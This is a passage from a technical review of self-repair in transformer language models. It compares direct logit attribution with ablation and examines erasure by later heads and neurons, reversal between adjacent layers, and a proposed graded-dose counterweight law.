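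Rushing and Nanda call the weakening of erasure under ablation "anti-erasure". When a backup head takes over, ablation understates the ablated head's contribution. Erasure happens even when nothing is ablated, so DLA overstates the head's net contribution, while ablation measures it. But the ablation result alone doesn't show that erasure occurred, because a head that adds 0.2 with nothing opposing it would give the same result.

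To show erasure, researchers need to find a later component that opposes the head in the unmodified run and does so because of the head's output. Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small is related, but the heads that do it respond to a predicted token, regardless of which components predict it.

### Head L0H2 in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear old information out of the residual stream. A transformer's heads and neurons produce far more numbers than the stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce. Janiak and colleagues looked for this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model in the style of GPT-2 with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of one vector is present in another with the projection ratio:

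$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|b|^2}$$

Here $b$ is the output of the head under study, and $a$ is either the residual stream at a later point or the output of another component. If $a$ is the stream, a ratio of 1 means the head's output is still fully present, and a ratio of 0 means nothing is left along its direction. If $a$ is the output of a later component, a ratio of −0.3 means the component removes 30% of the head's output.

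Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data. The output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stayed in the residual stream with a ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1. Six of the eight attention heads in layer 2 then wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. They removed less than 70% in a quarter of cases, and in another quarter they removed over 112.8%, more than L0H2 had added.

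The six heads could oppose L0H2's output without responding to it, by writing the same vector regardless of what L0H2 does. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input the six heads use to compute their values. They left the queries and keys unchanged, so the heads attended to the same positions as before. With this path cut, the projection ratio after layer 2's attention heads was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the clean run, and the individual heads' opposition fell close to zero. Janiak and colleagues attribute around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 to this path. The ratio fell further after layer 2 even with the path cut, which suggests that later components also erase some of the output.

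The value path also shows what kind of output an attention head can erase. Write $o_j$ for L0H2's output at position $j$, $s_j$ for the weight that an erasing head gives that position, $\sigma_j$ for the scale of the normalisation before layer 2, and $M$ for the matrix that combines the erasing head's value and output weights. The part of its output that comes from L0H2 is

$$\sum_j s_j \, \frac{o_j}{\sigma_j} \, M$$

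This is a weighted average over positions. It can cancel L0H2's output at the current position only if $M$ roughly reverses that output and the head attends either to the current position or to others where L0H2's output is similar. Attention heads can therefore most easily erase an output that changes little from one position to another.

### What erasure does to this head's DLA

The projection ratio describes vectors in the residual stream, so it doesn't directly measure an effect on a logit. Janiak and colleagues therefore used 30 more training samples to compare L0H2's DLA with the DLA of the part of the six heads' output that comes through the value path. They measured both on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position.

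The two were negatively correlated (r = −0.702), and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute. The correlation implies that L0H2's DLA explains about half of the variance in the six heads' response, so the percentage cancelled can be very different for a single prediction.

The 90.7% and 61% figures measure different things, so the second doesn't correct the first. The 90.7% covers everything that the six heads write along the direction of L0H2's output. The 61% covers only what depends on the value path, and only its effect on the difference between two tokens. The same heads also write in other directions, some of which affect the logits.

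Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output, picked four, and wrote a prompt for each that made it the model's top prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
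| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | a double underscore | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

According to DLA, L0H2 contributes to the lead on all four prompts. As in the earlier cupboard example, its DLA barely changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text instead. When they ran the same test on the other heads with the highest DLA on each prompt, their DLA changed a great deal.

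Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The test with unrelated text doesn't fully establish this, because an output that is the same on every text can still raise a logit. The evidence that later heads cancel most of L0H2's output comes from the erasure experiments, which used other texts. Because the researchers chose tokens that align with the head's output, the four prompts show that DLA can mislead in this way but not how often it does.

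The study doesn't report how far the logit falls when one ablates L0H2. The result would depend heavily on the replacement value. Suppose the head has a DLA of 0.50, later heads take back 60% of whatever it writes, and its output on an unrelated text would add 0.45 to the same logit. Leaving out the final normalisation, the two ablations would give:

| | Zero ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
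| Change in the head's direct effect | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Change in the erasing heads | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Ablation effect | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Matched gap | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Raw gap | +0.30 | +0.48 |

Under resample ablation, baseline mismatch accounts for 0.45 of the raw gap of 0.48, so attributing the whole gap to erasure would overestimate erasure. The matched gap avoids this error but shows almost no erasure, because the replacement is so similar to the original output that the erasing heads have about as much to erase as before. Mean ablation would have the same problem. Zero ablation disturbs the model more, but for a head like this one it is the only one of the three methods that removes the output whose erasure is being measured.

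Janiak and colleagues point out that they studied one head in one model. They recommend computing DLA over varied prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards particular tokens averages out, and using activation patching alongside it.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives some reason to expect similar problems with early heads in larger models. Oskin added vectors at different depths in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. These vectors were not the outputs of real heads, but DLA assumes that the whole vector survives, and that assumption looks much less accurate for early layers.

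Oskin also reports that the bottom two layers remove the input token from the directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens and store it elsewhere in the stream. When a projection ratio is near zero, the information may therefore still be present in a direction that later components can use but that has little direct effect on the logits.

### MLP layers that lower the top prediction

MLP layers can erase a head's output too. In the Chinchilla survey, McGrath and colleagues found that some late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit less after they ablated an attention layer. On sample prompts, the pattern of MLP contributions across depth stayed much the same, but many of the contributions shrank. These layers were already counteracting the attention layer before the ablation, which fits erasure better than it fits a backup that activates only afterward.

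It is less clear that the MLP layers are erasing any particular output. They might lower the top token's logit no matter which component raised it, which would keep the model from becoming too confident. McGrath and colleagues leave open what these layers respond to, and whether they recalibrate the model's predictions more generally.

If a backup head fully replaces an ablated head's contribution to the logit, an MLP layer that responds to the leading token's total support would subtract as much from the logit as before, while one that responds to the ablated head's own output would subtract less. Ablating whole attention layers doesn't distinguish these cases, because it changes every path to the MLP layers at once.

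### The neurons responsible

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect on a logit. Rushing and Nanda used this to look for erasure in individual neurons. They resample-ablated head 11 in layer 10 of Pythia-160M (L10H11) and examined the MLP in layer 11, the model's last layer.

Because Pythia's layers are parallel, no other component comes between this head and that MLP layer. Any change in the MLP layer's output at the current position must therefore come from the missing head output itself or from its effect on the scale of the layer's input.

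Rushing and Nanda selected the 2% of tokens on which the MLP layer most offset the ablation, then found the neuron that offset it most on each token. On most of these tokens, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. But the MLP layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, often by a lot. Measuring only a layer's total effect can therefore miss erasure by individual neurons, since a layer that adds 2.0 to a logit may contain a neuron that subtracts 0.3 from it.

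The researchers chose both the tokens and the neurons for their large responses, which weakens this evidence somewhat. If each neuron's direct effect varied only at random between the two runs, the neuron with the largest increase would usually have started unusually low, which could look like erasure. Choosing the neurons with one replacement text and measuring them with another would remove most of this problem.

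In a further experiment, Rushing and Nanda chose tokens by a head's direct effect rather than by the amount of repair. For one head in each of four models, they used the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. In LLaMA-7B, they used head 8 in layer 30. On over 40% of its tokens, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also report, anecdotally, that a few neurons often add up to most of the layer's total repair, but they give no summary figure because small changes to the set-up could alter it.

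Other neurons changed too. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer had small changes that largely cancelled out, while the other 60% hardly changed. Suppose ten neurons raise a logit by 0.09 in total after an ablation, while the rest contribute increases of 0.40 and decreases of 0.39. The layer's net repair is 0.10, and the ten neurons account for 90% of it. But they account for only about 10% of the layer's total change, which is 0.88 if signs are ignored. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most accounted for only about half of the total change measured this way.

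In GPT-2 Small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that did the most repair typically had negative direct effects before the ablation. In LLaMA-7B, only the top neuron did, so more of the repair in that layer may come from neurons that add more to the logit, as backup heads do, rather than from erasers.

The neurons also change from prompt to prompt. For L10H11, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron was listed for more than 16% of these tokens, which rules out a small fixed group of neurons that erases this head's output everywhere. But the neurons aren't interchangeable. A neuron picked at random from the layer's 3,072 would be in the top ten only about 0.3% of the time, and the most frequent one appeared roughly 50 times as often.

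Rushing and Nanda noticed that the same neurons often do the repair throughout a single prompt. They suggest that these neurons are connected to suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens. If so, the neurons that respond depend on what the head is predicting, and averaging a neuron's response over all text would understate its importance.

### Adjacent layers that partly reverse each other

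The most widespread evidence that components oppose each other comes from newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the other layers add, using about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

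In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. Separate comparisons of attention and MLP outputs showed that the MLP layers did most of the reversing.

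A similarity of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Similarities between random vectors of that size have a standard deviation of about 0.016. For the outputs of adjacent layers on unrelated tokens, the standard deviation is about 0.033 and the mean is close to zero. The reversal is modest as a projection ratio, though. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer removes 20% of what the earlier one wrote, compared with 90.7% for L0H2.

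To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output in the later layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The later layer's opposition to that output increased almost linearly with its size. The opposition therefore depends on the earlier layer's output and doesn't arise only because both layers respond to something further upstream.

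When the researchers removed the earlier output completely, the later layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially in the early layers. This resembles replacing the output more than erasing it. The researchers caution that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that a different mechanism may be responsible.

The later layer also doesn't reverse everything equally. Patrawala and colleagues calculated the layer's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. For a direction $v$ of length one, the number

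$$\lambda = v^{\top} J v$$

gives the response along that same direction. If $\lambda$ is −1, the layer cancels a small addition along $v$ completely, and if it is 0.5, the layer adds half as much again. For the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's output, the values clustered near −1 and near 0.5. Pairs of layers that didn't oppose each other had a single cluster around zero. (Those 50 directions together covered only a little over 15% of the output's variance, so the rest may behave differently.)

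Two heads in the same layer may write in different directions, so that the next layer cancels one head's output and strengthens the other's. DLA could then overstate the first head's net contribution and understate the second's. Knowing that the next layer removes a fifth of their layer's total output wouldn't help to correct either figure.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. The reversal would then help the model interpret the text, whereas the original idea was that clearing the stream frees space. They don't test this suggestion directly.

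The pattern can't be the general explanation for gaps between ablation and DLA, because it is absent in GPT-2, where researchers have documented such gaps in the most detail. It is also absent in the Phi models. Of the seven families, Rushing and Nanda's survey of single heads covered only GPT-2 (their LLaMA-7B is older than the Llama 3 family), so nobody has shown that models with stronger reversal between layers have larger gaps.

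The absence of the pattern in GPT-2 also doesn't show that nothing in GPT-2 erases a head's output. The comparison would detect erasure only if it affected a large part of a whole layer's output and happened in the next layer. In GELU-4L, L0H2 is only one of the heads in its layer, and its output passes through layer 1 almost untouched before the heads of layer 2 remove it. An average over adjacent layers could easily miss a head like that.

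Layers can also oppose each other in the residual stream without opposing each other in a logit. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a token's logit equals the second coordinate. One layer writes (2, 0.5) and the next writes (−0.25, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is about −0.2, yet each layer raises the logit by 0.5. The later layer reverses part of the earlier one's output, but only in the first dimension, which does not affect the logit. Connecting the reversal to DLA would require repeating the scaling experiment and measuring how each layer's contribution to a chosen logit changes.

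Contributions to the logit itself also often oppose each other. In eighteen models, Oskin split the predicted token's logit into contributions from individual neurons and from each number that attention heads output. The contributions that lowered the logit added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, a net total of 2 logits would consist of +16 and −14. Much of this cancellation may happen within individual heads, and DLA's value for a head already includes it.

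These negative contributions count as erasure only if they depend on the positive ones, and Oskin reports one possible source of such dependence. In the model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, about three-quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives. If that function shrinks certain directions, the layer will remove part of the output of any head that writes along them. Ablating such a head would then produce anti-erasure even though no later component is tuned specifically to that head.

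## Graded interventions and the claim of one underlying rule

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single mechanistic explanation, even though backup heads, copy suppression and erasure look like separate reasons for a gap between ablation and DLA. In their account, the later components that seem to compensate always respond to an upstream signal by a fixed amount per unit of signal, with or without an ablation, so deleting the signal only reveals an existing response. Rushing and Nanda, by contrast, concluded from their survey that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

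### Why one ablation can't settle it

An ablation compares two states, one with the signal present and one with it replaced. Here are two invented components and what each adds to a logit as an experimenter weakens the signal from full strength (1) to nothing (0) and then inverts it (−1):

| Signal | Component that switches on | Component that responds in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
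| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both components contribute 0 in the unmodified run and 0.30 when the signal is removed, so these two runs can't distinguish them. The second component contributes 0 in the unmodified run only because it gets 0.30 from other inputs and subtracts 0.30 in response to the signal. Telling the two apart requires testing intermediate signal strengths.

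### Any ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues build their scale from pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false, and ask the model whether each is true. They call the upstream neuron (or pair of neurons) that they disturb the core. Suppose the core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on the statement the model is reading and $a(x')$ on its partner. Setting the activation to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

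$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, which removes the true/false signal. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement, which inverts the signal.

Zero and mean ablation also have doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. For example, a hypothetical neuron has an average activation of 2.0 over the dataset. Its activation is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one in one pair, and 2.4 and 2.0 in another.

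| Statement | Activation | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, true | 3.0 | −2 | 0 |
| First pair, false | 1.0 | +2 | 0 |
| Second pair, true | 2.4 | −11 | −1 |
| Second pair, false | 2.0 | +11 | +1 |

Mean ablation removes the signal from the first pair. On the second pair, it inverts the signal for the true statement and leaves it unchanged for the false one. Zero ablation overshoots in every case, and for the false statements it strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

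Real doses also vary a lot. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, mean ablation sometimes produced doses as large as 5.1. For the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 in GPT-2 Small, the median dose was almost exactly zero, but 40% of prompt pairs fell outside −1 to +1 for L9H6 and 8% did for L9H9. Resample ablation within the task gives a dose near +1 if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind.

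Some of the scatter in measurements of self-repair could therefore come from differences in dose. We can't easily tell how much, because the dose scale depends on having a partner prompt. The next word of an ordinary web page has no obvious opposite, so we can't place the surveys of heads on ordinary text on this scale as they stand. With more than two alternatives, the dose also differs between downstream components.

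### The nested intervention and the affine law

The experiment needs two interventions, one to disturb the core and one to measure what a later component contributes in the disturbed model. The quantity they track is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the right answer minus that of the tokens for the wrong one. To measure a later component $r$ at dose $\lambda$:

1. Run the statement with the core set to $\lambda$ and record the margin.
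2. Run the partner statement with its own core set to $\lambda$, and record the activation of $r$. In the first pair above, a dose of 0.5 means a core activation of 2.5 on the true statement and 1.5 on the false one.
3. Run the original statement again at dose $\lambda$, but give $r$ the activation from step 2 and let everything after it respond.
4. Subtract this margin from the one in step 1.

The result, $E_r(\lambda)$, is positive if $r$ was supporting the right answer. It is a total effect, so it isn't a term in the exact decomposition into direct effects.

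The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At a dose of zero, the core has the same activation on both statements, so $\mathrm{own}_r$ reflects only the true/false information that $r$ gets by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$ is the response of $r$ to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call $r$ a counterweight if the slope is negative and a relay if it is positive.

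A counterweight can support the right answer in the unmodified model. For example, one direction in a Mistral attention head has $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.302$ and $\gamma_r = -0.083$. Based on the line, it adds about 0.22 to the margin in the ordinary run and about 0.39 when the core's signal is inverted. This looks more like a backup head increasing its usual contribution than an eraser suppressing the answer less.

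Ordinary ablation also complicates the law, because zero and mean ablation put the same value on both statements. The core then no longer distinguishes the statements, and $E_r$ should equal $\mathrm{own}_r$ whatever the dose, as Ahmad and colleagues derive in an appendix. Putting −2 into the equation therefore doesn't give the effect of zero ablation at that dose. The dose still matters if one compares $r$ with a fixed reference, as a change in DLA does. But the paper only calculates where zero, mean and resample ablation land, and measures downstream responses using graded swaps and a learned perturbation.

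### Results on true and false statements

The four models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8B), Gemma 2 (9B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Mistral (7B). For each, Ahmad and colleagues used between 478 and 598 pairs for which the model answered both sides correctly. The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models, and inverting it removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total margin.

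The researchers looked for later components by searching the weights for directions whose output raises or lowers the logits of words about truth and falsity. A direction is usually a single MLP neuron, but it can also be one channel of an attention head's output or a pattern taken from a matrix decomposition. The researchers fixed the list of directions before running any graded interventions.

Of the 81 directions that the cores could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Forty-nine of the 68 were MLP neurons, 18 were parts of attention heads, and none was a whole head.

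The strongest counterweight in Qwen is a neuron in layer 27 that lowers the logits of words like "false". On true statements, its contribution was −2.86 in the unmodified model and −0.50 with the core fully inverted (a dose of −1), so its opposition shrank by more than four-fifths. Its fitted line gives −2.94 and −0.62. The neuron began to support the right answer only at doses beyond −1. Of the 53 directions whose contribution changed sign at a dose the paper could locate, 32 did so beyond −1, where most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

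Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in the base models, so instruction tuning didn't create it. They also tried a quite different disturbance, a learned change to many directions at once. Fifteen of 31 directions supported both kinds of verdict under the swap, the learned change and the two combined.

### How much a straight line proves

The researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in these new measurements.

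The straight line predicts the responses at the new doses well, but any smooth curve through the fitted points would do reasonably well, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error (scaled by measurement error), and a quadratic gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues say that the test shows a smooth response but doesn't select the line over other smooth forms.

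The nested design also makes responses look straighter than they are. Write $f(\lambda)$ for the part of $r$'s activation that comes from the core when the core's signal for "true" is $\lambda$. The partner statement then has a signal of $-\lambda$. If the core's influence simply adds to $r$'s other inputs, and the margin changes by $w$ per unit of activation, a true statement gives

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + w\,[\,f(\lambda) - f(-\lambda)\,]$$

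Suppose $r$ is a switch that stays at zero until the signal is gone and then rises, $f(\lambda) = \max(0, -\lambda)$. The bracket then equals exactly $-\lambda$, which is a straight line. This measure can therefore fail to distinguish a neuron that switches on from one that responds in proportion, which is what the doses were meant to do.

The slope test would miss a different kind of backup, one that has its own information about the statement and contributes only when the core's signal is weak. Suppose it adds 0 at +1, 0.30 at 0, and 0 at −1. With equal weights, the slope through those three points is zero, so the backup would count as a direction without a reliable slope, not as an exception to the law. Seven of the 13 directions that failed the slope test had slopes close to zero. They may or may not be backups of this kind, because the test can't identify one.

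Adding a quadratic term barely changed the slopes, but this is uninformative for a similar reason. When the doses are evenly spaced on both sides of zero, the term has almost no effect on the slope, even if the response is strongly curved.

### Predicting the response from the weights

If the response is a fixed property of the model, it should be visible in the weights without running an experiment. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the residual stream with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. They scored the alignment against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Within each model, directions with better alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations ranging from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma.

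This improves on earlier accounts of self-repair, which mostly found the compensating components by ablating something and seeing what changed. But the prediction ranks the slopes without giving their size, and it ignores the sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The alignment also predicted how much each direction mattered in the unmodified model about as well as it predicted the slope (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.86), so it may be identifying directions that are important to the verdict generally.

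### The heads of GPT-2 Small

The test most relevant to attention heads uses the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The core here is two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and a partner prompt swaps the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers where the swap can affect them.

Seven of the ten heads had a reliable slope and a response that met the paper's standard for linearity. All seven were counterweights, including the copy-suppression head L10H7, the remaining name mover L10H0 and several backup heads. L10H7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest and about two-thirds of the total for all ten heads.

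Two of the other three heads, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly responded. The response of the third, the negative name mover L11H10, fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that L11H10 was responding partly to L10H7, so they repeated the experiment with L10H7 dosed along with the core. A straight line then explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%. This fits the earlier evidence that L11H10 often compensates for L10H7. But they adjusted the account only after L11H10 had failed to fit it, and the result shows that whether a head's response looks linear can depend on which other heads are free to change.

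The main GPT-2 results appear to use a different reference, in which the partner's activation comes from the unmodified model. Curvature doesn't cancel with this reference, so it is a better test of shape. All ten heads passed with the mirrored reference from the true/false experiments.

The criterion for counting a response as linear was also loose, since it allowed a quadratic term as large as the linear one. Among the nine heads other than L11H10, the ratio of the quadratic term to the linear term reached 0.57. At that ratio, a head's contribution changes over three times as much across one half of the range as across the other.

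As a control, the researchers checked heads that the swap can't affect, and none had a reliable slope. This result depends heavily on the measurements from the unmodified model. Without them, one of these heads had a reliable slope, and two heads that the swap can affect no longer did.

### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalisation could explain the changes they saw. If nothing else changed, rescaling the residual stream by a factor $g$ would turn a contribution of $E$ into $gE$. For the Qwen neuron on true statements, $g$ was 0.890 at the strongest dose, which would raise its contribution of −2.86 by 0.315. The contribution rose by 6.94, so rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change. That was the largest share among three neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the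 contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change.

The figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate that the final normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, because the two percentages have different numerators and denominators. The same rescaling can have a large effect on the whole logit and a negligible one on a single neuron's contribution. For example, suppose ablating a head with a DLA of 0.5 makes the final normalisation multiply everything by 1.02. If the token's logit is 12, this adds about 0.24, or 48% of the head's DLA. Suppose also that a later neuron contributes −0.30 before the ablation and 0 afterwards. Multiplying −0.30 by 1.02 gives −0.306, so rescaling accounts for −2% of the neuron's change.

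The interventions also differ in that deleting an output usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping it for another value may lengthen the stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit doesn't carry over to deletion because of this difference. The audit also covers only the last normalisation step, not the ones inside later layers, and they leave open the internal route by which the later components respond.

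### Does self-repair have a single explanation?

No single explanation accounts for everything Rushing and Nanda measured, because the final normalisation produces a gap between ablation and direct logit attribution even for Pythia's last-layer heads, which have no later components to compensate for their ablation.

The claim is more plausible if it covers only the responses of later components. Even then, a slope describes how a component's contribution changes, not what the component computes. Copy suppression gives L10H7 a negative slope, but a backup head could have one because it attends less to names already copied, and an MLP neuron could have one because its input weights happen to align with the core's output. The same equation fits all three, but predicting their behaviour on a new kind of text would require a different explanation for each.

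Gupta and colleagues provide independent evidence on part of this. In GPT-2 XL, copy-suppression heads lowered the right name's lead by 0.41 logits before any ablation. Ablating ten retrieval heads removed 0.32 logits of that suppression, much as the counterweight account predicts. The account also fits their comparison of Pythia models. Suppression before ablation was about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, and its reduction offset about 73% of a half-logit loss in the smaller model but just over 10% in the larger one.

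But the release supplied only a third of the total repair of 0.97 logits in GPT-2 XL. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits, which the counterweight account explains less well. In Pythia, the backup heads don't add more when only their own input loses the retrieval heads' output. Their increase therefore can't come directly from a fixed response to that output, although they might be responding to something in between, as L11H10 does.

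Other experiments also show that compensation doesn't require complete deletion. The backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* responded more as the name movers got weaker. Gupta and colleagues found compensation when they reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, which damages the heads but leaves them running. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, while the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. These results make a sudden switch less likely as the usual explanation, but neither experiment establishes that the response is proportional.

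Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a component that barely responds to the core in the unmodified model and becomes active only under ablation. Finding one would contradict their account in that setting. Their search wasn't well suited to finding one, because it covered only directions with readable vocabulary and used a task with a one-word answer.

It is also unclear how much of the compensation the law accounts for. The 68 of 81 is a count of directions, most of which have very small slopes. The paper estimates that the compensating directions restore between 6% and 11% of the margin that the swap destroys in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. A separate calculation for a single Gemma neuron gives 17% on true statements and 25% on false ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Neither estimate measures the fraction of all downstream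 compensation that comes from counterweights. Finding that fraction would require measuring the whole gap for a core, then holding the counterweights fixed and measuring how much of the gap remains.

The paper came out in October 2026, and no other group seems to have published a replication or a reply yet. A useful replication would apply graded interventions to whole attention heads and compare each later component with a fixed reference so that curvature can't cancel. It would also include components that were not selected for their vocabulary.

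## Why a gap can be real when its proposed explanation fails

A researcher can show that ablation and DLA disagree about a head without knowing why. It takes further evidence to show that a particular mechanism, such as a backup head or copy suppression, causes the gap, and the gap is still there if that explanation turns out to be wrong.

Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability (whether information can be read out of a component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Measuring a gap requires an intervention effect, the middle rung. The claim that L10H7 produces the gap by copy suppression concerns a mechanistic role, the top rung.

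### What it takes to establish a gap

Most of the requirements are checks from earlier sections: working ablation code, several replacement values, prompts that weren't used to choose the head, and the same baseline, positions and units for both measures. The confidence interval for the average gap should also exclude zero.

Huang calculates intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing 2,000 new samples from the test prompts, with repeats allowed, recalculating the average effect each time, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. To get an interval for the gap between DLA and the ablation effect, one should calculate the gap on each prompt and then resample those values. Comparing separate intervals for the two can be misleading, because both vary a lot from prompt to prompt and tend to vary together. If a head's DLA ranges from 0.2 to 2.0 and the ablation effect is always 0.1 smaller,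 the two intervals may overlap heavily even though the gap is 0.1 on every prompt. Tokens from the same document also resemble each other, so a survey of ordinary text should resample whole documents.

Repeating an experiment on the same prompts doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts. *Causal Localization* reports five runs with different random seeds, but three of its four kinds of prompt are fixed strings, so for those the runs repeat identical inputs. It gives these results as single values and acknowledges that agreement between the runs doesn't test new prompts.

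### What an explanation must add

An explanation of the gap should predict which component changes, by how much, and on which prompts. It should also predict what happens when an experimenter blocks the change. Write $G$ for the matched gap and $G_B$ for the gap that remains when component $B$ stays at its output from the unmodified run. The block closes

$$K_B = G - G_B$$

If $B$ causes the gap, $K_B$ should be a large part of $G$, and larger than the same quantity for matched control heads.

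*Conditional Co-Ablation* applies a test like this to the name movers in GPT-2 Small. To find candidates, the researchers ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers already ablated. A head's score is the growth in its effect on the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

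This score ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The researchers then repeated the search with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 because ablating them did similar damage at a similar depth. The figure fell to 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The backup heads therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. They also kept about 80% of their growth when the researchers held the normalisation scales fixed, so rescaling accounts for about a fifth of it.

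The blocking test gave a less clear result. Ablating the name movers raised the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. Holding those heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by only 0.57, presumably because other components compensated for the rest. Doing the same with eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37, so a drop of 0.57 isn't far outside what random heads produce.

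The random heads were also poor controls. Only heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond when the layer 9 name movers are removed, and those layers hold 23 of the 141 remaining heads. If the researchers drew from all 141, a typical set of eight contained only one or two heads that could respond. Drawing the controls from the last two layers would be a fairer test. The eight heads with the highest growth scores did better than the documented backups, since holding them fixed produced a drop of 0.90 with a spread of only 0.07.

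### How explanations fail

The component proposed to explain a gap may not change. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) re-examined the backup heads by replacing head outputs with outputs from sentences about unrelated people. Three of the four obvious candidates to take over, the backups that closely resemble name movers, had the same effect on the logit difference to within about 0.02 whether or not the name movers were in place. These were L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. Some less obvious candidates did change when the name movers were not in place. The effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

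These are total effects, so a head's direct effect could still have grown if later components cancelled the growth. But someone who had explained the name movers' gap with L10H10 would need another explanation, and the size of the gap would be unchanged.

A component can also respond strongly without the outcome depending on it. Suppose a backup head adds 0.60 more to a logit after an ablation, but holding it fixed lowers the logit by only 0.10, because copy-suppression heads then subtract less. The backup head did contribute to the logit, even though the model didn't need it to.

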